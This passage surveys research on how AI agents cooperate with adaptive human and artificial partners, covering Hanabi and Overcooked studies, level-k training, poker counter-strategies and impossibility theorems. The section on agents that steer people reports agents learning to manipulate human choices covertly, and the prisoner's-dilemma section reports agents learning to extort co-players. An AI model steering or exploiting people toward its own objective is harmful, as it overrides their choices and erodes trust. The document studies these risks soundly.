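Games with real people avoid the faults of proxies, but they are expensive and their results are noisy. In early trials, Knott and colleagues found that people differed so much that measuring robustness would have required huge samples. People also adapt, so a good score may reflect the person's flexibility more than the agent's.

Counting specific actions can reveal differences between agents that their scores don't show. In Yu and colleagues' kitchen with distant tomatoes, all the agents scored about the same with people who made onion soup. But when a pot already contained tomatoes, the new agent correctly added another tomato an average of 1.41 times per game, while the other agents never did.

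A good score doesn't guarantee that people will want to play with an agent again. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games with SmartBot and three with an Other-Play agent, without being told which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training was designed for unfamiliar partners. The scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They rated it higher on nearly every question, including trust and teamwork, and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively. With only 29 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in score, but a difference that small probably wouldn't explain so clear a preference.

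In 2025, Siu and colleagues looked for measurements that would predict people's preferences. They had 241 people play with eight programs from their pool. The score a person and a program achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the program. The program's scores with copies of itself and with other agents were weak to moderate predictors. Some measures of how varied a program's actions were, and of how often it made moves that look irrational, predicted preferences better than the team's score did. One such move is discarding a card that the player already knows can be played. Siu and colleagues suggest that training should discourage moves that a person would see as mistakes, even if they do little harm to the score.

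Fairness can also affect which partners people prefer. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of artificial partners and found that neither the person's score nor the partner's had a noteworthy effect on the choice. People preferred partners whose scores were closer to their own, and they disliked being outscored by the partner more than outscoring it.

People sometimes prefer the agent that scores highest. In a study by Yang and colleagues, 66 people played a cooking game with three agents, which averaged 476, 370 and 356 points. The highest-scoring agent was the favourite of 48 people, the second of 8 and the third of 10. People may well choose the better player when the difference in score is large, and choose based on other qualities when it is small.

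## What changes when the partner adapts to the agent?

When people adapt to an agent, its policy changes the behaviour that its partner model has to predict. A model trained to imitate people in recorded games predicts how they act with the partners they had in those games. After a few games with a new agent, people learn its habits and change their own. In Carroll and colleagues' study, players learned to stay clear of the self-play agents' fixed delivery routine, which recordings of human pairs could not have shown in advance.

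Suppose a robot and a person keep meeting in a corridor, where they can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. Each moves to the side the other used last time. If the robot starts on the right and the person on the left, they swap sides at every meeting and block each other forever. A model that gives the person an even chance of keeping left or right is correct on average, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer one side. If the robot stayed on the right for one more meeting, the person would move to the right too, and they would pass from then on. To find this solution, the robot needs to know how the person responds to its moves.

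A partner model can include people's responses to the agent, but data on those responses are hard to find. Recordings made before the agent existed don't contain them. If the developers record people playing with the agent and retrain it on those games, people adapt to the retrained agent too.

### Models within models

One approach is to model the partner as someone who is also modelling the agent. Theorists formalise this as an interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), in which the hidden state includes the partner's model of the agent. That model may contain a model of the partner, and so on indefinitely, so they stop at a fixed level. A level-zero agent responds only to its surroundings. A level-one agent tries to work out which level-zero policy its partner is following. A level-two agent tries to work out what a level-one partner believes, and can act to change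 those beliefs. In the corridor, a level-zero robot always keeps right, and a level-one person watches the robot and matches it. A level-two robot picks a side and stays there because it expects the person to match it.

The computation required rises steeply with each level. Suppose an agent considers ten possible models of its partner, and each of those imagined partners considers ten possible models of the agent. A level-two agent has to work out 10 + 100 = 110 policies, and a level-three agent 1,110. The agent also has to track what every imagined partner would believe after each move.

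*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this calculation by training the levels one after another. The test is a version of Overcooked in which two cooks work on opposite sides of a counter. They can make any of three salads, and every salad needs one ingredient from each side. They can't talk, and they have 40 steps to deliver one salad. A round is five such episodes with the same partner.

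The level-zero cooks are scripts that each make only one salad. The researchers trained level-one cooks with all three scripts, so these cooks learned to go along with a partner's choice. They then froze ten of the level-one cooks and trained the level-two agent with them. The agent uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to summarise the round so far, and has no explicit beliefs about its partner.

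The partners never learn at the same time as the agent, so the two can't develop a private code. In a comparison, agents that did learn together succeeded in every episode with their own partners but in only 19% of episodes with unfamiliar ones. Biswas and colleagues also prove that private codes can't arise at any level if each agent finds a policy that is a best response to all its training partners at once, which real training doesn't guarantee. An earlier theorem shows that no learner can cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, and the restriction to levels avoids that result.

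The researchers tested the level-two agent with new level-one cooks. They also trained five existing kinds of agent in two ways, with the scripts and with level-one cooks. The success rates were:

| Agent | Trained with scripts (%) | Trained with level-one cooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63 | 82 |
| PACE | 56 | 83 |
| Generalist | 53 | 87 |
| LIAM | 50 | 70 |
| LIAMX | 35 | 92 |
| LILI | 44 | 68 |

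Every agent did better after training with level-one cooks, and three of the existing designs outperformed NestRL's own, so the gain evidently comes from the training partners rather than from a particular design. But the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with different random seeds, so these results show only that training with partners who follow its lead helps an agent work with other such partners.

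Level-one cooks tend to wait. When paired with a script, they settled on a salad after their partner did in 85.5% of episodes. Two waiting cooks can run out of time, and the level-two agent learned to choose first. It did so in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for agents that had trained only with scripts. When it chose first, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time. Success didn't depend significantly on who chose first, but this comparison leaves out the episodes in which nobody put anything on the plate, where waiting does the most harm.

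In a larger kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent didn't know which two. The level-two agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the existing methods trained with scripts. The agent would pick up an ingredient and hold it. Partners who could use that ingredient reacted after a median of 12 steps, and those who couldn't reacted after 29. After a wrong guess, the agent switched in 61% of cases, but only 21% of those episodes succeeded. Since its first guess was right 87% of the time, such recoveries accounted for less than 2% of all episodes. Most of its success probably came from remembering what the partner had done earlier in the round.

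Twenty-five people then played with the level-two agent and with PACE, the strongest existing method when trained with scripts. Teams delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with the level-two agent and in 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Over the five episodes of a round, success rose with the level-two agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also rated the level-two agent as more adaptive. The two agents differed in both design and training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the levels. It also doesn't show that people reason at level one, because a partner that makes an early, visible choice may be easier for anyone to work with. Two agents can also clash if both insist on choosing.

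### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

When interests conflict, an agent may gain by influencing what the other player learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Early methods calculated how the agent's policy would change the opponent's next learning step, so they had to assume a learning rule for the opponent. Others made one agent learn slowly while its opponent updated many times. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the assumed learning rule nor the difference in learning speed is necessary if the agents adapt to each other during a game.

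The game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds, in each of which both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. In a single round, defecting always scores 1 point more than cooperating. Over many rounds, the best response depends on the co-player. Against a co-player who tosses a coin every round, always defecting averages 1 point per round and always cooperating averages 0. Against one who repeats the agent's last move 90% of the time, always cooperating averages 0.8 points and always defecting averages 0.2.

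Each agent played half of its training games against another learner. In the other half, it faced a fixed strategy defined by five random numbers, which are the probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nothing told the agent which kind of co-player it had. Under these conditions, the learners came to cooperate with each other. This happened both with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and with a new method in which the agent chooses action a after history h with probability

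π(a|h) ∝ p(a|h) · exp(βQ(a|h))

Here p is a network's prediction of what the agent itself would do, and Q is the reward that the same network predicts for the next 15 rounds. The formula resembles piKL's, with the agent's own predicted behaviour as the anchor. With β = 0.01, an advantage of 10 points raises the odds of an action by only 11%. The network then retrains on the resulting games, so small changes can build up over 30 phases.

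To find out why cooperation emerged, Weis and colleagues separated the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to recognise a strategy and switch to the best response within a single game, without changing its weights. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gain. The extorter earned about 0.9 points per round with the new method and 1.25 with the standard algorithm, whereas mutual cooperation yields 1 point.

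Suppose an extorter cooperates with probability 0.8 after a round in which both players cooperated, 0.5 after only its opponent did, 0.3 after only it did, and 0 after both defected. An opponent who always defects soon earns nothing. The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time, which earns it 0.43 per round, while the extorter gets 1.29.

Finally, the researchers let two extorters train against each other, and both became more cooperative. This may be because each extorter gives the other a reason to cooperate more. For example, two copies of the simple strategy end up defecting forever and earning nothing, but either could earn 0.43 by always cooperating. In some runs with the standard algorithm, the extorters later fell back into defection.

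Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start of each game whom they were playing. The researchers gave each agent the numbers that defined a fixed strategy, or a label if the co-player was another learner. Agents also ended in mutual defection when they trained only against another learner, without the fixed strategies. In both cases, the agents had little reason to learn to adapt during a game, and an extorter can't shape a player who doesn't adapt. The second result is harder to interpret for the new method, because the researchers also used random moves in place of the games from which its network first learned.

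The experiments show that this sequence can occur with small networks and one set of payoffs. Weis and colleagues suggest that it could scale to foundation models, the large networks behind chatbots, because those also adapt during an interaction. A two-action game is weak evidence for this, because cooperating is a single action that the co-player sees immediately. In most tasks, a player has to judge from ambiguous behaviour whether the other cooperated, and can easily reward or punish the wrong behaviour.

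The fixed length of the game also matters because nobody can retaliate after the last round. A player who counts rounds should therefore defect in that round, and by the same reasoning in every round before it. The researchers treat 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game because their networks are small, but a more capable learner might count the rounds. The agents were also selective about cooperating and often defected against fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate.

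### A hedge for competitive games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a best response to a model gives up the guarantee of an equilibrium strategy, so an opponent who departs from the model can exploit it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts the agent most. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as a game that begins with a chance event, seen only by the opponent, which determines whether the opponent has to follow the model. The restricted Nash response is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game. At p = 0 it is an equilibrium strategy for the original game, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. For any p above zero, no strategy with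 the same or a smaller worst-case loss does better against the model.

In a competitive version of the matching game, the agent wins 1 point if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose that, under the model, the opponent plays A 80% of the time. If p is below 0.625, an opponent who is free to choose can play B often enough to bring A's overall share down to one half, so the agent tosses a coin and averages zero against any opponent. If p is above 0.625, A stays more likely than B, so the agent always plays A. This earns 0.6 points per round if the model is right, but loses 1 point per round if the opponent always plays B. Poker involves many decisions, which can change at different values of p, so the agent's strategy changes more gradually.

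Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. For each response, they chose p so that even a perfect opponent could exploit it for only about 100. Each cell below gives the average winnings against the program in that row, then against the other seven programs in the tournament:

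| Opponent modelled | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

Against A80, a weak program, the restricted response won seven times as much as the equilibrium strategy, though less than a third as much as the best response. But it roughly broke even against the other programs, while the best response lost heavily to them. Against S1399, which plays close to an equilibrium, the restricted response won almost as much as the best response.

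The hedge still depends on a good model. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009), the researchers found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response both easier to exploit and less profitable. The model was guessing in situations it had never seen, much like a clone outside its recordings. They therefore gave each situation its own p, based on the number of times n that the opponent had acted there. One version uses

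p = P_max · n/(1 + n)

With P_max = 1, the agent ignores the model where it has no observations, and gives it a weight of 0.5 after one observation and 0.9 after nine. Responses of this kind didn't overfit to the model, and a similar rule gave useful results even with few observations.

Later work extended the method to larger games. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports a version that can achieve more than half of the possible gain while remaining almost unexploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its confidence in the model during play.

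The method suits opponents who might try to minimise the agent's payoff, but a teammate has no reason to do that. In the cooperative matching game, an agent playing a restricted response with p = 0.5 to the same model would choose A at random half the time and earn 0.5. This protects it from a partner who works against it, but always choosing A would earn 0.8 if the model is right.

### When the agent steers people

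An agent with a good model of how people adapt can use that model to change what they do, even if nobody programmed the agent to do so. For example, if people go another way when their path is blocked, the agent may learn that blocking the path increases its reward.

Suppose passing on the right of the corridor earns the robot 1 point and the person 0.5, while passing on the left earns the robot 0.5 and the person 1. Blocked meetings earn nothing. The person starts on the left but gives in after two blocked meetings. Over ten meetings, a robot that goes left earns 5 points and the person earns 10. If the robot insists on the right, it earns 8 and the person earns 4. A robot that maximises its own reward will go left if it models the person as always keeping left, but will insist on the right if it knows the person will give in. If it maximised the sum of the two rewards, it would go left,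 for a total of 15 points instead of 12.

Steering can also improve a team's results. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) trained Overcooked agents entirely from recordings of human pairs, without a simulator. In one task, soups counted double if the human partner delivered them. The agent learned to put a plate next to the person, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. No recording contained this manoeuvre, but in some games a player put a plate on a counter, and in others a player picked up a nearby plate. The training method can combine such pieces because it estimates how valuable each situation is, whichever game it came from.

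In another task, soups made only of tomatoes counted double. The agent estimated its partner's current strategy and blocked the way to the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes. In tests with ten people, teams scored more with this agent than with agents that did not explicitly model the partner's strategy. With a scripted cook who always picked up onions, all the agents scored about the same, so the advantage seems to come from changing what the partner did. Hong and colleagues also note that teams scored much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence because any team needs time to prepare its first soup.

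The benefit depends on whether the agent's objective is right. Suppose the person is avoiding tomatoes because a customer is allergic to them. Blocking the onions then does harm, and an agent that is better at steering the person does more of it. Hong and colleagues give recommender systems as a real case, where influence with the wrong objective wastes people's time and contributes to polarisation.

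Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an agent to steer people towards an arbitrary choice. Like Carroll and colleagues, they trained it against a network that imitated recorded human behaviour. Participants repeatedly chose one of two squares, and the agent decided before each choice which squares would pay a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task, but its goal was to make people choose one square, the target. It tended to reward the target when the person was likely to choose it, and the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. The imitation network had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so most of the effect carried over to people. In a social exchange game, Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train an agent that steered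 people towards a fair outcome.

People can resist steering more easily if they notice it. A cook can see that someone is blocking the onions, but the participants who chose between the two squares saw only a smiling or a sad face after each choice. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) proposes a way to audit reward schedules for this kind of hidden influence.

An agent that steers people can also lose their trust. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) compares three versions of a robot in a merging task with people. When the robot openly gave way, people trusted it most, with a median rating of 5, but they increasingly took advantage of it. When it used only influence, it held them back, but the median rating was 2. A third version, which also took trust into account, made people give way just as effectively as the influence-only version, and they trusted it significantly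 more, with a median rating of 3 (p = 0.0128).

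## Can any learner be sure of cooperating with every reasonable partner?

Some adaptive partners forgive an agent's mistakes, while others hold a single mistake against it forever. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a small repeated game to show what an unforgiving partner can cost. The agent chooses A or B in every round, its partner chooses X, Y or Z, and the agent's reward is:

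| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays X as long as the agent plays A, but switches to Z for good if the agent ever plays B. Another plays Y as long as the agent plays B, but switches to Z for good if the agent ever plays A. An agent that knew which partner it had could earn 2 per round. But it has to make its first move before it has seen anything, and either move makes one of the two partners switch to Z. If it opens with A with probability p, it can average at most 1 + p with the first partner and 2 − p with the second. The most it can guarantee is therefore an average of 1.5, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B and then always playing that move.

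### Two kinds of regret

Loftin and Oliehoek measure such losses by adaptive regret. Let V(σ,φ) be the agent's long-run average reward per round when it follows policy σ and the partner follows φ. Given a set E of simple alternatives, such as always playing A and always playing B, the adaptive regret of σ is

max_{e∈E} V(e,φ) − V(σ,φ)

Adaptive regret compares the agent's reward with what it would have earned by following the best alternative from the first round, given how the partner would have reacted. Ordinary regret, which theorists call external regret, holds the partner's actual moves fixed. Suppose the agent opens with B against the first partner, who plays X in the first round and Z in every later round. Against those same moves, always playing A would have earned 2 points more in the first round and nothing more later, so the ordinary regret over 1,000 rounds is 0.002 per round.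 The adaptive regret is 1 per round, because the partner would have kept playing X if the agent had always played A.

Ordinary regret can also be too high. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, cooperate forever. With the payoffs used earlier, each earns 1 point per round. The other player always cooperated, and always defecting against those same moves would have earned 2 per round, so each player's ordinary regret is 1 per round. But a player who always defected would actually earn 2 points once and then nothing, because the other player would copy the defection. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that if both players keep their ordinary regret low in this game, they end up defecting.

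### Partners who forgive

A partner who punishes one wrong move forever is an extreme case, so Loftin and Oliehoek also study partners who always forgive. They call a partner flexible if the agent can test any alternative in a trial of limited length. Formally, each alternative e has a long-run value μ_e, and if the agent follows e for s rounds, its average reward differs from μ_e by at most c/s^r in expectation. The constants c and r, with r above 1/4, must be the same whatever happened before the trial. An algorithm published in 2003, which tries the alternatives for long enough and favours the best, has no adaptive regret in the long run with such partners.

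Flexibility excludes some ordinary ways of learning, such as fictitious play, in which a player responds to the average of the other's past play. Suppose the partner in the game above shares the agent's reward and learns this way. If the agent plays A for 1,000 rounds and then switches to B, the partner keeps playing X until the agent has played B about as often as A. The agent earns nothing for about 1,000 rounds after the switch and 2 per round after that. A 500-round trial would make B look worthless, and a 5,000-round trial would do the same if the agent had first played A for 10,000 rounds.

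Loftin and Oliehoek therefore use a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if the long-run value of permanently switching to any given alternative doesn't depend on what happened before the switch. They prove that fictitious play is open-ended towards all fixed actions in every shared-goal game with finitely many actions. An agent can eventually recover from any mistake with an open-ended partner, but there is no limit on how long recovery may take.

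### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem shows that forgiveness of this kind is not enough. For every N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player and rewards between 0 and 1 in which every learning algorithm fails with some open-ended partner. With that partner, its adaptive regret is at least

½[(N − 2)/N − d]²

where d can be any positive number below (N − 2)/N, however small. The bound is about 0.06 for N = 3, 0.32 for N = 10 and 0.48 for N = 100. The game is the matching game with N options, and the alternatives are to choose the same option in every round.

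The proof constructs a partner for each learner. In this example there are ten options, and the first case is a learner that always settles on one eventually. The partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. It then reliably matches only the option the learner was least likely to settle on, and answers every other option at random. The learner has at most a one in ten chance of having settled on the right option. If it settled on another, it earns 0.1 per round, although always choosing the right one would have earned 1 in the long run. Its regret is at least 0.8, apart from d.

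Now suppose the learner never stops trying other options. Whenever it turns to a new one, the partner works out how long the learner will probably stay, acts at random for that long, and starts to match only if the learner stays longer. Longer trials just make the partner wait longer. The learner therefore sees almost nothing but random play and earns about 0.1 per round, though it could have earned 1 by staying with any option. Its regret is at least 0.9, apart from d.

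A learner can also decide at random whether it ever settles. Let γ be the probability that it never settles when its partner acts at random. Its regret per round is then at least 0.8 − γ in one construction and at least 0.9γ in the other. The larger of these bounds is smallest when γ is about 0.42, so for any γ the learner loses at least about 0.38 per round in one of the two constructions. The published bound is a simpler and slightly weaker form of this result.

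The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every open-ended partner, but it doesn't show that learners will fail with ordinary partners. The construction gives each learner its own worst partner, who knows the learner's algorithm and uses it to avoid coordinating. A partner who shares the reward loses as much by this as the learner does. With a partner that uses fictitious play, the example that motivated the weaker condition, an agent can succeed in the matching game by never changing its choice.

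It also allows partners that no computer could run. If a learner is not guaranteed to settle, its partner may have to make a prediction that no program is guaranteed to finish computing. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt for a reason. For example, a partner's policy could be required to be the simplest best response to some belief about the agent. A partner who is sure that the agent will always play A then has no reason to make a threat, because always playing X is simpler and earns as much. Another option is to limit how many levels of reasoning a partner uses, as Biswas and colleagues later did with their salad-making cooks. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove a guarantee under either assumption.

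### Limits on the partner's memory

Later theorems concern how much of the past a partner can use before learning becomes impossible. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies tasks with many states, repeated over T episodes. In each episode, the opponent reacts to the learner's current policy and possibly to earlier ones. Policy regret is how far the learner's total reward falls short of what it would have received by using the best single policy throughout, with the opponent reacting to that policy. If the opponent can remember everything, then for every learner there is some opponent against which its regret grows in proportion to T, so its average regret per episode never shrinks to zero.

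A short memory alone doesn't solve this. Even if the opponent reacts only to the current policy, and always by the same rule, a tiny change in the policy may provoke a completely different reaction. In the worst case, the learner has to try its policies almost one by one. With two actions, ten states and ten steps per episode, there are 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Nguyen-Tang and Arora get a useful guarantee by also assuming that the opponent reacts similarly to similar policies. Regret over T episodes then grows only in proportion to √T, so four times as many episodes halve the average regret per episode.

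Liu and colleagues return to repeated games and a measure close to adaptive regret. They prove that no learner can make its average regret vanish in general unless the opponents' memory is imperfect. The policy with which the learner is compared must also have an imperfect memory and change slowly. A fixed memory of the last few rounds isn't enough for this, because a player can use its own recent moves to carry a message about older ones. Their condition therefore makes the influence of the past fade. If the last L rounds are the same, a different earlier history may multiply the probability of any action only by a factor between

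1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1))

for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.5 and nine identical rounds, older events can change a probability by only about 0.1%.

Under this condition, and with a slowly changing comparison policy, low regret is possible in principle, but the general method needs a solver for an optimisation problem that may be intractable. The condition also excludes fictitious play, which gives the first round as much weight as the last. Even strict tit-for-tat fails it, because one move by the other player changes the probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. One of the paper's more practical algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The whole history could then raise an action's probability from 0.5 to at most 0.57, so the algorithm's guarantee covers only partners who hardly react. Another algorithm allows stronger reactions if the partner's way of reacting changes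 slowly and its choices always remain somewhat random.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

An older line of work, called rational learning, makes assumptions about what the players believe. Kalai and Lehrer proved its central theorem in 1993. The players repeat a game forever, see one another's actions, know their own rewards and value later rewards less. Each holds independent beliefs about the others' policies and plays a best response to them. Every player's beliefs must give positive probability to any course of play that can actually happen. This holds if each player gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the policies the others actually follow. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, the players almost surely reach a point after which they play almost as in an ε-equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than ε by changing policy.

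An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. Each player considers only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about these policies is another policy of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They may cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever.

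The example also shows why the assumption is hard to satisfy. If tit-for-tat is added to the list, the best response to the enlarged list is not on it. Two players who both reason this way would each follow a policy that the other considers impossible. This is the missing-type problem from earlier, but here a longer list is not enough to solve it. To have a grain of truth, a set of policies must contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

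Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that four attractive properties of such a set cannot hold together. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, state them as follows:

- The players learn to predict one another.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of actions.
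- For every policy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only picks actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best response in the set.

The result covers repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others. The most a player can guarantee with one fixed action must also be less than what it could earn by replying to the other players' most damaging choice. The matching game meets both conditions. Always playing A guarantees only 0, while the agent can earn 0.5 against a partner who tosses a coin, which is the partner's most damaging choice.

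Foster and Young found a different obstacle in 2001. In the competitive version of the matching game, a rational player randomises only if it values both actions equally. Adding a small random amount to each reward makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so neither player randomises. But a player that could predict a deterministic opponent would beat it every time. The players must therefore either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their beliefs.

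Leike and colleagues nevertheless constructed a large set with a grain of truth. It contains every policy that a computer program can carry out, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Ordinary programs can't compute these responses, because two programs that predict each other may never finish. The construction therefore gives every player a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that reports whether a given program, which may itself consult the oracle, will output 1 with a probability above p. Suppose a program uses the oracle to find which output it is more likely to produce, 0 or 1, and then produces the other. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely.

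Wyeth and colleagues explain why the negative results don't apply here. The set violates Nachbar's third property, because some of its randomising policies have no suitable deterministic counterpart. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards, and because the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, also say that it did not fully prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and they supply the proof.

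If the players don't know the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough for them to learn best responses. Leike and colleagues describe two players in the competitive matching game, one of whom repeats A, A, B while the other always plays A. They win two thirds and one third of the rounds, and either could win every round by changing strategy. But each starts with a strong belief that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so neither changes. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent using it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, they come to play approximate best responses to one another in any computable environment.

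These results are compatible with Loftin and Oliehoek's theorem. A rational learner gives later rewards less weight and only has to respond well from its current situation onwards. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the fiftieth round makes up about 0.5% of the total weight, so an agent loses little by giving up on a partner who needs 1,000 rounds to start cooperating. Adaptive regret, by contrast, depends only on the long-run average.

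For an agent that meets strangers, the oracle is the weakest part of the argument. Provisional answers can approach the oracle's true ones, but nobody can tell when they are close enough. All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They speculate that this might be reasonable for members of a common culture, but that comes close to assuming the prior agreement that strangers lack.

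### Imitate, then commit

People who work together often share conventions, and an agent may be able to learn these by watching. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) proposes a model of such a population, which it calls socially intelligent. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) works out how much an agent must observe to cooperate with members of such a population. Two players repeat a game for T rounds, and each has private preferences that determine its rewards.

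The model makes two assumptions, which hold with probability at least 1 − δ. First, every member is consistent, meaning that its ordinary regret averages at most ε per round over the game, whatever its partner does. Second, any two members are compatible, meaning that when they play each other, both earn at least as much, to within ε, as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

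Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Two consistent players may settle on the worse of two conventions, and records of such games can't teach an agent how to reach the better one. Compatible players who aren't consistent might open with a secret sequence of moves and punish anyone who gets it wrong. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) adds that in a game of limited length, even a forgiving partner may not have time to forgive.

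Even under both assumptions, an outsider needs data to cooperate, because the population may have a greeting that the outsider doesn't know. A five-round greeting in which each player has two actions has 1,024 possible joint sequences. In the worst case analysed in the 2024 paper, an agent that has seen half of them fails the greeting in about 48% of meetings.

The agent therefore learns from records of K games between members, which include each player's preferences. It aims to keep "altruistic regret" low, meaning the partner's average shortfall in reward compared with the unbeaten equilibrium that is worst for the partner. This measure leaves out the agent's own reward, though Loftin and colleagues expect that in practical tasks, what is good for the partner will usually be good for the agent.

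A pure imitator would have to copy a member for the whole game. Under the 2024 method, imitate-then-commit, the agent copies a member for only S rounds, long enough for members to reach a good outcome. It then picks one of the partner's actions from those rounds at random, weighted by how often the partner took it. For the rest of the game, the agent chooses its own actions at random, with the same frequencies as in the rounds where the partner took that action. A consistent partner should adjust to this fixed behaviour.

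In the matching game, suppose the pair matched on A in 60% of the first rounds and on B in the other 40%. The agent then picks one action at random, A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and plays it in every later round. Either way, a partner who adjusts to that action earns 1 per round. If the agent instead made a new random choice each round with the same probabilities, the partner could earn at most 0.6 per round on average.

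The theorem puts the average altruistic regret at no more than

2δ + q + [2(T − S)/T + 1]ε

where q is the imitation error. With N actions and M possible sets of preferences, q is at most

N^(2(S+1)) M S² log K / K

The exponent contains S, the length of the imitation phase, instead of T, the length of the game. With two actions and one set of preferences, bringing this bound on q down to 0.1 takes about 17 million recorded games if the agent imitates for five rounds, and about 10³⁷ if it imitates for fifty. Replacing T with S greatly reduces the number of recorded games needed, but that number still grows exponentially with S.

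The proof seems to need a stronger assumption about the partner, because consistency limits regret only over the whole game. Suppose members of a population play A for 60 rounds, B for 40, and A for another 100. The agent imitates them perfectly for 100 rounds and then commits to B. A partner who keeps to the convention earns nothing for the next 60 rounds. By round 160 it has earned 100 points, the same as if it had always played B, so it has no ordinary regret. It can therefore ignore the agent for those 60 rounds and still satisfy the definition of consistency. The guarantee holds if the partner also has low regret over the later rounds alone.

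"Cooperation" also has a narrow meaning here when interests conflict. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so two members who always defect count as compatible. The learners in Weis and colleagues' experiments did better than mutual defection by influencing each other.

### Do people and trained agents fit the assumptions?

Loftin and colleagues conceded in their 2023 paper that people are unlikely to use an algorithm that keeps ordinary regret low against every opponent. They proposed a weaker standard, which requires a player to do only about as well as fictitious play would have done against the same moves. This standard is more plausible because people adjust to a partner's habits, as some of Carroll and colleagues' players did. But the 2024 guarantee assumes the stronger standard.

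Whether the compatibility assumption holds depends on who is included in the population. The experienced Hanabi players on hanab.live, who share published conventions, may come close to satisfying it. People in general do not, since the beginners in Hu and colleagues' study scored badly even with human experts. Çelikok and colleagues argue that workplaces satisfy it, because coworkers adapt to one another and need conventions that let them work with new teammates.

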